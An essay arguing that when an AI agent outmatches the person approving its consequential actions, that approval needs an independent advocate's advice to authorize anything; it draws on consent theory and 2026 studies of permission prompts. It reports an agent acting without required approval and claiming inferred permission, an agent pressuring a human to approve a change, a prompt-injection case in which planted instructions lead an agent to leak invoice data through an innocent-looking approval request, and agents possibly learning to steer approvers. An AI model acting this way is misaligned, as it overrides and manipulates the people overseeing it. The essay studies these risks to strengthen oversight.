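# Independent Advocates as a Condition for Meaningful Human Approval of AI Actions

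## What it means to approve an AI system's action

An AI agent is a computer system, usually built around a large language model, that carries out tasks as well as answering questions. It can search an inbox, edit files, place orders or move money through other software, with permissions that somebody has given it. Some of these actions are hard to undo, so developers often add an approval step, in which the agent asks a human to say yes or no before such an action takes effect. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, describe the approval prompt as "the main point at which human judgment enters an agentic workflow".

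Approving an AI system's action allows the system to proceed. People also tend to treat approval as making the action legitimate, so that the person who gave it has little ground for complaint later and bears much or all of the blame if things go wrong. Whether approval does this is a question about consent that is much older than AI. Philosophers and lawyers have studied it for the sake of patients, borrowers and research volunteers, who often give consent to someone who knows far more than they do.

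### The approval step

OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, a guide for software developers, gives the example of a support agent told to cancel order 123. When the language model tries to call its cancel-order tool, which the developer has marked as needing approval, the run records an interruption instead of cancelling the order and returns a saved record of the work so far. The surrounding application collects a decision, and the same run resumes from where it stopped. Since the application can store the record, the decision may come seconds or days later. OpenAI allows for approval by "a person or policy", so a rule that somebody wrote beforehand can make the decision instead of a human.

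Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, found that 15 of 21 agent products paused for a person's approval as of April 2026. Most of them present one command at a time, while a few present a whole plan or the changes to a file, with the old and new text side by side. The person can usually choose "allow" or "deny", and often "always allow", which grants a standing permission. A smaller number of systems let the person edit the action first. Some prompts show only "Allow this action?", which Wang and colleagues remark leaves people more or less guessing. Many products show the literal command, which most people other than programmers cannot read. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, propose that the prompt show the operation and its target, the kinds of data involved,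 the sources that influenced the agent, the authority it is relying on, and alternatives such as approving once or narrowing the request.

AI agents sometimes act without the human approval they appear to require. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tested five commercial agents in the early summer of 2026. With the Claude chatbot set to "Needs approval", it created an email draft without asking. When asked about this, it said it had inferred permission from their request. Some companies now openly replace human approval with automated checks. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic announced that its programming agent would by default stop asking about each action, since users approved 97% of the prompts anyway. In October it extended the change to most of its Claude apps. Routine decisions now go to an automated checker, an AI system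 that allows or blocks actions itself rather than advising a human. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. If other companies follow, fewer decisions will reach a human, and those that do will have higher stakes on average.

### Maria and the other parties

Suppose Maria owns a small firm. Her AI agent proposes pledging the firm's premises as security for a five-year supply contract, which would let the supplier have the building sold if the firm fails to pay what it owes. The agent's case for the deal rests on 400 pages that Maria cannot check. Her screen shows a summary and two buttons, and the agent asks for an answer today. In one variant, the only difference is that the agent's maker earns a fee from the supplier.

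The agent is the acting system, which proposes the action and asks for approval. Maria is the approver. Her firm is the deploying organisation, which chose the agent and gave it access to the accounts. The developer built the agent. Surapani and colleagues arrange such parties in layers, with the human user at the top, then the deployer, the main agent, any helper agents it calls on, and finally the tools. Authority should pass down through the layers and never grow. The developer has no layer in this scheme, though in the fee variant Maria has most reason to worry about the developer's interests. Most designers of permission systems likewise assume that the developer acts in good faith. Of the 21 designs that Michael and Roesner reviewed, only one treated the agent's provider as a possible adversary.

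Maria is user, deployer and approver at once. In a larger company, different people hold these roles, and the approver may be a professional overseer, such as a purchasing clerk whose job is to approve or reject what the agent proposes. Maria can take whatever risks she likes with her own firm's building, but the clerk is risking her employer's property, so she can approve only what her employer has authorized her to approve. She also has a manager who may care more about the length of the queue than about any one item in it.

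Neither woman can sign away the rights of third parties. Millum and Bromwich (2018) explain in *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* that consent normally changes rights and duties only between the person who gives it and the person who receives it, and only for the act in question. A patient who lets her doctor draw blood has not given anyone else permission to put a needle in her arm. Maria can pledge the firm's premises but not the neighbour's, and she cannot waive wages her staff have already earned.

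Other people may feel the effects of the deal without having any right at stake, such as a rival who loses the same supplier. Hodel and Kotut (2025), in *AI Has No Rights*, would give those people a say too. Their ideal is that AI systems should affect only people who have explicitly approved them, even when the effect comes from somebody else's use. They concede that this is "practically infeasible" and add a complaint procedure for people who were not asked. Even on the narrower view, Maria's approval does not change the claims of outsiders.

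### Valid authorization

If the agent had pledged the building without asking, Maria could object that it had no authority to do so, and its developer might have to answer for the loss. The right kind of approval makes the pledge her decision and any loss hers to bear. Valid authorization is approval that makes an otherwise impermissible action permissible and shifts responsibility for it. "Approval" by itself means any act of saying yes, whatever its quality. Millum and Bromwich similarly define valid consent as consent that succeeds in waiving a right, and they point out that this definition does not specify when consent succeeds.

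According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, the usual view in medical ethics is that the person consenting must be capable of deciding, informed, and acting voluntarily. Nobody doubts Maria's capacity, which leaves the other two conditions to examine. Approval is informed if the person understands what the action is and what may follow from it, and voluntary if it does not result from improper influence by the party who benefits.

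Philosophers disagree about how much the approver has to understand. Beauchamp and Faden (1995), in *Informed Consent*, require "substantial understanding" and a substantial absence of control by others. Millum and Bromwich require much less: the approver must know that she is consenting, how to give or refuse consent, and what she is consenting to. People can fail to meet even this standard. In their example, a doctor asks to "draw" a patient's blood, and the patient agrees, thinking she means to sketch it. His agreement does not give the doctor permission to use the needle.

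A click, then, can fall short of authorization. Beauchamp and Faden distinguish two senses of informed consent. In the first, a person autonomously authorizes something. In the second, the person's approval satisfies an institution's rules. Each can occur without the other. A thoughtful minor may autonomously authorize a treatment even though the hospital's rules treat the consent as void, and an adult may sign a form that meets the hospital's rules without understanding it. Maria's click will satisfy the software's rules. In computer security, "authorization" means finding that a request falls within policy and the permissions somebody has delegated. A system can make that finding correctly even if the person who set the permissions didn't understand them.

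Stating a preference is also different from authorizing an action. *SemaClaw* (2026), a framework for personal AI agents, builds this difference into its software. The agent sends a permission request when it is about to use a tool that needs consent. When it only lacks information, it sends a question and uses the answer in its next step. If Maria tells her agent that she prefers fixed prices to variable ones, she has not thereby agreed to risk the building to get them.

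Explaining the deal to her is also different from asking for her permission, though professionals have confused the two. In a 1982 survey that Beauchamp and Faden cite, only 26% of American physicians mentioned the patient giving permission or agreeing when asked what "informed consent" meant to them. Most seem to have thought it meant the doctor giving the patient information.

Later acceptance also differs from approval. Suppose the agent pledges the building without being asked, and Maria finds out in the spring, likes the prices and lets the arrangement stand. Lawyers call this ratification, and it may well bind her from then on. But nobody had authorized the pledge when the agent made it, and by the time she heard of it, she could refuse only by undoing it. Predicted acceptance is even weaker. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers patients who refuse a treatment although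 a reliable algorithm predicts that people like them will be glad they had it. Under the standard requirement of consent, these patients can still veto the treatment.

Human oversight includes more than approving actions. It also covers watching what agents do, keeping logs, stopping runs, and investigating afterwards. An engineer who shuts down a misbehaving agent is overseeing it without authorizing anything. Maria is the one who can authorize the pledge, even if she never opens a log.

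### The outmatched approver

Inequality between the parties is an old problem for consent. *Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy* (Singh, 2022) lists an imbalance of power or information among the major pitfalls of the consent people give to computer systems, along with having no practical choice but to agree. AI agents can widen this imbalance in several ways at once. An approver is outmatched when they cannot check the acting system's case for its action and the system can predict or shape their responses.

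The agent can draw on all 400 pages and on broad knowledge of contract law and market data, while Maria knows her trade, her customers and how much risk she can tolerate. She has little time to close that gap, because the answer is due today. Just reading the documents once, without checking any figures, would take her more than thirteen hours at two minutes a page.

Maria also depends on the agent for what she sees. Hossain and colleagues describe a case where a user tells an agent to send an outside auditor only summary totals. Hostile instructions planted in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file, and the agent then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved, the tool is permitted, and the file name looks ordinary. The breach happened several steps earlier, and the permission prompt doesn't show it. Similarly, the summary Maria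 reads could be accurate in every line but omit the one clause she would have refused.

Prediction and persuasion concern Maria herself more than the documents. Michael and Roesner describe a system that predicts what a user would permit from a limited set of her past decisions. It is meant to spare her some prompts, but a developer could use the same sort of prediction to find the version of a proposal she is most likely to accept. Persuasion need not involve falsehood. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a doctor who puts the hopeful news at both the beginning and the end of a prognosis, and counts this as a mild form of manipulation whose effect on consent is an open question. An agent can draft a hundred such arrangements in the time a doctor takes to draft one. The influence may even change what a person wants. *Consent and the Formation of Preferences* (2026), an essay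 on the American Philosophical Association's blog, discusses someone whose society has given her so little information that she comes to prefer what it expects of her. According to the essay, consent based on such preferences tends to strike us as less than fully effective.

A person is outmatched only when both parts of the definition apply. Someone who buys a sealed electronic device cannot check what is inside, but the device cannot respond to her hesitation with new arguments. An old friend may know exactly how to talk her into buying a coat, but she can still try it on. Being outmatched also depends on the decision. Maria is a competent adult, and she can judge perfectly well whether the same agent should cancel an order for printer paper. Being outmatched does not imply that the agent is deceiving her, and the supply contract might be an excellent deal for her firm.

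### The question and the proposal

If Maria presses "approve" this afternoon, has she authorized the pledge or only said yes to it? *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, suggests that AI systems should ask before any consequential action, such as making a large transaction or dismissing an employee, and that pressing "Okay" should not be enough. The person would have to understand the reasons for the action, its drawbacks and its benefits, and the AI system might have to teach them the background and even quiz them. The system seeking approval would then also be teaching and testing the person who gives it.

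Under the proposal, when an AI system asks an outmatched person to approve a consequential action, her approval counts as valid authorization only if an independent advocate has advised her first. An independent advocate is a person or AI system that advises the approver, owes loyalty to her alone, and is not under the control of the party seeking approval. Maria's advocate might be a solicitor, or a second AI system from an unconnected company that goes through the 400 pages and tells her what it found. She would still make the decision, but if she approved the pledge this afternoon without an advocate's advice, her approval would not authorize it, however sincere it was.

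## How well people review what AI agents ask them to approve

Most approval steps rely on the reviewer to catch a bad proposal. In 2026 several research groups tested how often people do. Anthropic ran the largest of these experiments before making automated checks the default in its programming agent, Claude Code.

A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers to do coding work with the agent in a purpose-built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The dangerous command could not run, because only the text on the screen had changed. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while Anthropic's automated checker blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). About 17% of testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session refused it,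 compared with about 5% of those who had already answered 50 or more prompts.

People may do better in their own work than these numbers suggest. The testers were not in their own codebases, so they had no data to lose, and some may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do much damage. Anthropic was also justifying a change to its product. A checker that blocked everything would have scored 100% on this test, so the 89% means little without a false-alarm rate. Anthropic's earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put that rate at 0.4% of the company's employees' ordinary actions. That version of the checker also missed 17% of a small set of real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted.

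Evidence from real use shows a similar but less dramatic pattern. Anthropic had a model grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among sessions where users approved actions by hand, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of sessions under the automated checker. Because these users were doing real work, the result partly addresses the worry about the testers. But people who prefer to approve by hand may also do riskier work, which the comparison does not rule out.

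### Prompts and plans

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, but this doesn't prove they are careless, because most of the prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, so people are capable of saying no to it.

Plans come up less often than prompts and are usually in ordinary language, while a prompt may show a line of code. A plan also tends to arrive before the work starts, when the user still has her own idea of what she wants and can easily ask for a revision. We can't tell from this comparison which of these differences matters most.

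A person may approve a bad command because she didn't look at it, because she didn't understand what it would do, or because the agent's explanation persuaded her. The log shows the same approval in each case, but the remedies differ. An inattentive approver needs fewer requests or a rest. An approver who can't understand the request needs a clearer display or help from someone who can read the material. These remedies do little for an approver whom the agent is influencing, since the agent may produce both the clear display and the persuasive argument.

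### Inattention

When requests come too often, people stop paying close attention to what they are approving, which Anthropic and others call approval fatigue. Many users also avoid the requests. Anthropic found that by June 2026, almost half of the active users of Claude Code's terminal version had written a standing rule that lets some commands run without approval. Many of these rules were broad enough to allow practically any command. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission prompts switched off.

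*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and traces 105 of them partly to the user's review. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without approval prompts. According to the paper, users did this because the alternative was answering hundreds of prompts per session.

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% skim them, and 20.6% approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" because the requests kept looking alike.

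People probably overstate how careful they are in self-reports like these. In the same survey, 76.6% said they look more closely at requests to write, to delete or to gain extra privileges. Yet 86% of Anthropic's testers approved a plainly dangerous command. The testers may have been less careful than the programmers surveyed, or programmers may be less careful than they think.

The rarity of bad requests may matter as much as fatigue. Each of Anthropic's testers saw one planted command among dozens of ordinary ones. People were better at catching bad requests in an experiment where they were common. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Eleven were part of the task, and seven went beyond it, such as buying a $25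 airport lounge pass or reading the user's private messages. The 34 participants who had to approve every action allowed 94% of what the task required and 40.3% of the overreach. They averaged under eight seconds per decision.

Not all of that 40.3% is error. Yan counted anything outside the assigned task as overreach, including a phone call to the airport to confirm the flight, which 88% of these participants approved. Some of them may have thought the call was a good idea, and approvers are entitled to authorize things they didn't ask for. That explanation is less plausible for the 35% who let the assistant read private messages.

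Showing people fewer prompts did not reduce the share of overreach they approved in this experiment. In another group, a model approved eight routine actions and asked people only about the remaining ten, which included all seven cases of overreach. These participants approved 46.1% of the overreach, slightly more than those who answered all 18 prompts. Eighteen prompts may be too few to tire anyone, so the result provides little evidence about a programmer answering her 200th prompt. It does suggest that people still approve a good deal of overreach when they are rested and have few prompts to review.

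Yan also had a third group write standing rules for four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and they chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. When the assistant later asked about overreach, they approved it two times out of three. Participants in all three groups reported a high degree of control, so an approver's sense of control is a poor guide to how well she is protecting herself.

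### Inability to understand

Even an attentive approver can make the wrong decision if the prompt leaves out information she needs or she can't interpret it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* includes 31 reports in which the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. A request to run an installation script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains to run.

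Hossain and colleagues, who gave the earlier example of the invoices and the auditor, measured how much reviewers benefit from better information. They asked 80 unpaid volunteers to judge 12 requests each, half of which violated the user's original instructions. Each volunteer used one of four interfaces. Two of the interfaces contained the same facts, but one listed them in chronological order and the other combined the relevant ones into a statement of what the action would do, such as sending the auditor a file built from raw invoice rows.

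| What the approver saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Comprehension | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| Details, original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

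Sessions lasted about 20 minutes, so fatigue can't explain much of the 55%. Volunteers with the short description often lacked the facts that made a request unsafe, and being more careful would not have supplied them. Volunteers who were given the facts approved far fewer unsafe requests, though they took about twice as long and found the work more demanding. The benefit of stating the consequence is less certain. With 20 people per interface, the estimated gap between the last two rows was 7.9 percentage points in favour of the statement, but the data are also compatible with no gap. When a violation depended on several earlier steps, volunteers with either interface approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests.

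Alert people using the best display let through about a quarter of unsafe requests, in a study where half of the requests were unsafe. The tasks were also small, with at most 12 steps each. Maria would need someone to gather the consequences from 400 pages, and she would have to trust whoever did it. Hossain and colleagues took their facts from a separate recorder that never relied on the agent's own account of its actions, whereas Maria's summary comes from the agent.

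Expertise doesn't reliably help people notice when an agent has been compromised. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) had 303 people carry out realistic tasks with agents that an attacker had turned against them. Before the tasks, about three quarters of the participants felt confident that they could spot problems with AI. With only a general warning at the start, 8.6% noticed anything wrong. When an alert interrupted their work, the figure rose to 25%. People with advanced technical backgrounds did no better than the rest, and possibly a little worse. Li and colleagues think the experts judged the quality of the agent's output and took the process behind it for granted. If this carries over to the purchasing clerk, her knowledge of purchasing won't help her notice that something has gone wrong inside the agent.

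Programmers show a similar mixture of confidence and doubt. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 73% said they fully understood what their agents do, but 62.6% had doubted whether an agent was doing what it claimed. In the interviews, where people had to explain themselves, almost half described their understanding as partial or absent. One interviewee remembered approving an action and then watching the agent do something different from what they had expected.

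*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that these problems are more than early flaws in a new technology. An approver has to pursue her own goal while supervising an agent that produces plans, reasoning and tool calls faster than she can read them. To judge each request properly, she would have to be an expert in the task, remember what the agent did earlier, and foresee what might follow. She also sees the agent's recommendation before forming her own view, which biases her judgement towards it.

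Their central claim is that "oversight degrades the overseer". It extends an argument that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made in 1983 about industrial automation. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, so she is least prepared when the machine fails and she has to take over. On this view, a clerk who only approves purchases will slowly lose the ability to tell a good purchase from a bad one.

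Mitchell and colleagues respond to the objection that people will learn how far to trust agents, as they did with search engines. They argue that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, whereas an agent asks her to authorize a series of actions while it is still carrying them out, and that agents are changing faster than people can learn how they behave. This is reasonable, but it comes from a position paper that reports no new experiment. Much of the paper's evidence that people lose skills comes from other uses of AI, such as writing essays. The claim that approvers get worse over the long term is therefore a plausible extrapolation, which nobody has yet tested by measuring approvers over years.

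Mitchell and colleagues propose different remedies for different failures of review. Enforced breaks, rotation between tasks and planted errors would help keep the clerk alert. Regular practice without the agent would preserve her skill. Writing down her own view before she sees the agent's recommendation would reduce its influence on her. They also suggest that nobody should approve an action they benefit from. These remedies would do little for Maria, because she never had the legal knowledge that the 400 pages require. She is facing only one decision, and she isn't tired or out of practice.

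### Influence

Yan described each action neutrally, and Hossain and colleagues did not show reviewers the agent's own account. Real agents explain and recommend actions, and can answer objections. The best evidence on how this might affect reviewers comes from persuasion experiments, most of them about politics.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. In three of them, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human who was trying to persuade them, and then rated it again. The AI systems moved opinion 8.2 points further than randomly chosen members of the public. They beat the top performers from a persuasion tournament by 5.6 points and elite debaters, including four world champions, by 4.6. In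 the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. Those who had talked to an AI system gave 14.7 pence more on average than those who had talked to professional canvassers, whose firm had spent years raising money for the same charity.

The advantage seems to come from volume. The AI systems wrote 294 words per reply with almost no delay, while the debaters wrote 54 and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held an AI system to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters with extra coaching. The number of checkable claims in a conversation closely predicted how much people changed their views. Accuracy mattered much less. Participants could hardly tell when claims were false, as the share of false claims was almost unrelated to their sense that the other side had lied or made things up.

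But changing someone's opinion is different from getting them to approve something. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, measured both what people did and what they thought. In two experiments with 14,779 British adults, a short conversation with an AI system raised the share who signed a real petition, with their name and email address, by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points. The control groups talked to an AI system about a neutral topic.

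The versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not collect the most signatures, and the two effects were not significantly correlated across conditions. In the second experiment, which tested eight strategies, giving people facts about the issue was among the best at changing their minds and the worst at getting them to sign. The AI mostly changed the opinions of people who had not supported the petition, while most of the extra signatures came from people who already supported it.

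We therefore can't assume that approvals would rise by about the 4.6 or 8.2 points found in the policy experiments. The petition and donation results are a better guide, since approving is also a single act at the end of an exchange. But participants gave up only an email address or part of a pound, and the researchers paid them for the conversation. People may well resist harder when the decision affects their own building.

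Other differences make Maria easier to influence than a participant in a political experiment. She chose the agent and gave it the task, so she has some reason to trust it. She probably wants a good supply contract, so she is more like the petition's existing supporters than its opponents. She also probably doesn't have firm opinions about security clauses, whereas many voters have them about policy.

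The effects fade, but that wouldn't protect Maria either, because an approver only has to be persuaded until she clicks. At follow-up, typically ten months after the debating experiments, the AI systems' effect on participants' opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect on giving had disappeared within about five months. By the time Maria had second thoughts, the building would have been security for the contract for months.

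In all these experiments, the researchers had told the AI system to persuade. An ordinary agent may have no such instruction, but training could push it in the same direction. Mitchell and colleagues describe a possible feedback loop in which developers treat approvals as a sign of success and train on them, which rewards whatever tired or hurried people say yes to, such as confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. This could happen without anyone intending it, but it is still a hypothesis, with no measurements to support it. At least one agent has applied pressure more directly. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report*, an agent in a 2026 test tried to pressure a human into approving a change, and the human refused.

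Closer attention is the remedy for fatigue, but it may increase the agent's influence, because someone who reads everything the agent writes takes in more of its argument. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, people's feeling that they had learned a lot was as strongly associated with false claims as with true ones. If Maria felt well informed after her agent spent an hour teaching her about the contract, that feeling would be poor evidence that she understood it.

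## The argument that an outmatched person's approval is not authorization

People often approve actions that they should have refused, but this doesn't show that their approval has no force. Someone who signs a lease without reading it still owes the rent. To show that Maria's approval would not authorize the pledge, one needs an argument that links her position to the moral effect of her approval. The argument for independent advocates has five premises:

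1. Some actions are permissible only if the right person has validly approved them.
2. Approval is valid only if it is informed and free.
3. If the acting system controls the approver's information and can predict her responses, her approval is no evidence that it was informed or free.
4. Advice from an independent advocate can make approval informed, or free, or both.
5. No cheaper safeguard does this as well.

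If all five premises are true, an outmatched person's approval of a consequential action should count as valid authorization only after an independent advocate has advised her. The first three premises are mostly philosophical. Whether advocates help, and whether a cheaper safeguard would be enough, are empirical questions that depend on how human and AI advisers perform in practice.

### Actions that need approval

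According to *Consent and Normativity*, philosophers and the public almost universally accept that valid consent can make an otherwise impermissible act permissible. Pledging the building would be impermissible without Maria's valid consent, because it puts the firm's property at risk and only she has the right to do that.

Much of what an agent does doesn't need new approval. Faden and Beauchamp (1986), in *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence*, note that even when a doctor and patient share decisions, they can leave routine, low-risk matters to the doctor. Maria can similarly leave the printer paper to her agent. The argument also covers only rights that Maria can waive herself, since advising her would not help outsiders.

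### Theories of valid consent

Most theorists accept that valid approval must be informed and free in some sense. They disagree about why, and the disagreement affects what an advocate would have to do.

Faden and Beauchamp require more than substantial understanding for authorization. The person must also use her own right or power to give someone else the right to act, take on at least some responsibility for what follows, and understand that she is doing both. A patient who goes along with a treatment because the doctor ordered it is only assenting. They compare him to a child who submits to a school principal's spanking without permitting it. An approver who clicks "allow" because the agent seems to be in charge may be assenting in the same way.

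On this theory, it doesn't matter where the understanding comes from. A physician who needs an operation may already know everything relevant before her surgeon explains it. If Maria somehow understood the contract, her approval could be valid even though the agent's summary was useless.

Miller and Wertheimer (2011), in *The Fair Transaction Model of Informed Consent*, reject this standard for clinical research. They argue that it neglects the balance of risks and benefits, because a volunteer with less than substantial understanding can't validly join a study even if she wants to and joining would probably do her good or at least no harm. They also think the standard is unfair to researchers, who get no clear notice of when a volunteer's consent will count and become responsible for more of her understanding than is reasonable. They propose instead that consent is valid if it comes out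 of a fair transaction, so its validity depends heavily on how the researcher has behaved.

Jansen (2022), in *Two Models of Informed Consent*, illustrates the difference with a patient called Ellen, who has had a fair opportunity to learn about a procedure but doesn't want to. If fairness is what matters, her consent can be valid. Jansen then imagines a research volunteer with the same attitude. If we think a researcher who knows the volunteer is uninformed shouldn't enrol her, Faden and Beauchamp can easily explain why, but a theory based on fair opportunity has trouble doing so. Jansen concludes that medical care and research need different models of consent. Because a researcher has aims besides the volunteer's good, one could argue that Maria's agent normally resembles the doctor, but resembles the researcher in the variant where its maker earns a fee from the supplier.

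These theories lead to different rules about advocates. If approval requires substantial understanding, an advocate must make sure Maria understands the deal. If it requires fair treatment, a genuine offer of advice might be enough, even if she turns it down.

Millum and Bromwich think valid consent requires very little understanding, but they are strict about disclosure. Their 2021 article *Informed Consent* compares two trials of a drug that has risks A, B, C and D. In one trial, the researcher knows only about A and B and discloses both. In the other, the researcher also knows about C but doesn't disclose it. Both researchers mention that there may be unknown risks. The two volunteers understand the same things, yet only the first volunteer's consent seems valid. Millum and Bromwich infer that disclosure exists mainly to stop the person who wants consent from controlling the decision by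 choosing what to reveal. Withholding a decisive fact invalidates consent even when the motive is kind, such as sparing the volunteer worry. Explaining the risks in English to someone who speaks only Spanish is no better than not disclosing them.

This puts a heavy burden on a capable agent. In Millum and Bromwich's account, the person seeking consent has to disclose a fact if she knows it, has reason to think it relevant to the decision, and judges that the other person would reasonably expect to hear it. Maria's agent has processed all 400 pages and may be able to predict which clause would make her refuse. So the abilities that let the agent outmatch Maria also increase how much it ought to tell her, in a form she can use.

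*Informed Consent, Disclosure, and Understanding* (Dougherty 2020) considers both the stronger party's conduct and the weaker party's position. In one example, officials dig up hazardous waste without publicizing the danger, and a pedestrian who takes a shortcut through the site gets hurt. The officials can't excuse themselves by saying that the pedestrian chose the route. More generally, if someone has a duty to help you decide and their failure to do so explains your choice, they can't use that choice to justify interfering with what is yours.

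But the stronger party may do everything possible and still not obtain valid consent. Dougherty describes a medic who finds a refugee trapped in a damaged shelter. Moving the refugee carries a 50% risk of paralysis. Waiting for engineers would avoid that risk but carries a 10% chance that the shelter collapses first and kills the refugee. The two share no language, so the medic can only gesture, and the refugee gives a thumbs-up. Since the refugee doesn't know about the risk of paralysis or the alternatives, the thumbs-up isn't valid consent, and the medic must act in the refugee's best interests.

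Dougherty's account is probably the most useful of these for AI agents. It explains why a dishonest agent can't rely on the approval it gets, and why an honest one may also fail to get valid approval. It also sets a standard people can reach. The approver has to know that the major risks exist, roughly how large they are, and what else she could do. Maria has to know that she could lose the building, how likely that is, and whether another supplier would deal with her without the pledge, but she doesn't have to master the contract.

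Approval must also be free, and an influence can undermine that freedom even when the person understands what is happening. Kiener (2021), in *When do nudges undermine voluntary consent?*, imagines a man who publicly urges everyone to volunteer for medical trials but has never joined one. An investigator with a grudge surprises him on live television by asking him to take part in a trial. The man recognises exactly what the investigator is doing but, with the audience watching, says yes anyway.

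But a hidden influence can be harmless. In another of Kiener's cases, a patient refuses to believe that she has cancer, partly because she is prejudiced against her black doctor. The doctor sends a white nurse from the patient's religious community, whom the patient is biased to trust, to ask her to take the evidence seriously. The nurse's influence relies on this bias, but it only gets the patient to look at the evidence, and she then decides based on what she finds. Kiener counts her consent as valid. He proposes testing an influence by asking whether one could justify it to the person herself. An agent would pass this test if it moved the most dangerous clause to the top of Maria's summary, but would fail if it invented a deadline.

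### What a yes proves

If approval must be informed and free, somebody has to be able to tell when it is. The obvious signs are that the approver said yes, answered some questions correctly, and didn't complain. *Consent across power differentials* (Kumar, 2024), a short post on an online forum for AI safety researchers, argues that signs like these become unreliable when one party has a lot of control over the other. The stronger party can manipulate any indicator of whether it is respecting the weaker party's wishes, "even inadvertently".

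Kumar's example is a babysitter who knows from experience what a child will notice, feel and ask for in different surroundings. Even a well-meaning babysitter has to put the child in some surroundings, and that choice partly determines what the child will want. Maria's agent is in a similar position, because it has to present the contract in some order and at some length, and it may be able to predict how she will respond to each version.

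Adding more signs may not help. In a comment on *Consent across power differentials*, one reader observes that powerful people find it hard to avoid flatterers even when they try, because flatterers also learn not to seem like flatterers. Similarly, if a developer added a quiz to Maria's approval screen, an agent rewarded for approvals during training could learn to coach her through it.

The point can be put in terms of probability. A yes is evidence that approval was informed and free only if people are more likely to say yes when it is than when it isn't. By Bayes' theorem:

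odds after the yes = odds before the yes × P(yes, if informed and free) ÷ P(yes, if not)

Suppose the agent gets a yes 90% of the time whether or not the approver understands. The yes then doesn't change the odds that the approval was valid. If people who don't understand say yes only 60% of the time, a yes is 1.5 times as likely from someone who understands, and a 50% chance that the approval was valid rises to 60%. A yes could even be slight evidence that the approver did not understand if the agent's summary is persuasive enough, because people who understand a contract sometimes find a clause they would refuse.

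Approval is therefore "no evidence" only in an extreme case. Real agents have partial control, and people's answers still carry some information. Even with the barest prompts, volunteers in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues approved legitimate requests more often than unsafe ones. A weaker version of the premise is easier to defend, namely that approval becomes less informative as the agent's control grows, and too uninformative to rely on alone when the stakes are high.

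Maria can read the summary, question the agent, look through its log, and complain later if something goes wrong, but these weak checks may not add up to a strong one. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, gives a reason, starting from central banks, where the checks work separately. A bank's reasoning may be hard to follow, but legislators can still question its officials and replace its leaders, so a weakness in one check doesn't spread to the others. This works because the legislators, with help from economists on their staff, can judge the bank's performance for themselves. If an AI system were so far beyond its overseers that they could not judge its performance, transparency, questioning and sanctions would all weaken together, because each depends on that ability.

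Maria's checks likewise all depend on her ability to judge the contract. Without it, she won't know which line of the log matters, what to ask, or when she has grounds to complain. Rules that send decisions back to her are no better. Yan found that participants who had told an assistant to ask first went on to approve much of its overreach.

Rost's argument is conceptual and concerns a hypothetical superintelligence with the authority to govern, so it applies only partly to Maria. Rost distinguishes reasoning that people can't access from reasoning that no human could follow even with full access. Maria's 400 pages are like a judge's 200-page opinion, which is difficult but which a diligent reader can follow. She can't check them by tonight, but a solicitor could check them in time. Her checks fail together because they all depend on her. Someone who can judge the contract without relying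 on her or the agent might make them independent again. If agents began to base their proposals on reasoning that no human could follow, a human advocate would be outmatched too.

### Weak evidence and void approval

These premises do not establish the conclusion, because a yes may be poor evidence of understanding even when the person did understand. Suppose Maria worked through an almost identical contract last year. Her approval would be informed, and on Faden and Beauchamp's theory it could authorize the pledge, although nobody could tell from her click that she understood. Millum and Bromwich also distinguish whether consent is valid from whether there is good evidence that it is. If a patient mishears a request to draw his blood and says yes, his consent is invalid, but the doctor may be permitted to go ahead if she has no reason to suspect a misunderstanding.

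The premises therefore support the conclusion that the people behind an acting system shouldn't treat an outmatched person's approval as authorization unless they have good evidence that it is valid. The stronger claim that her approval doesn't count requires an additional rule.

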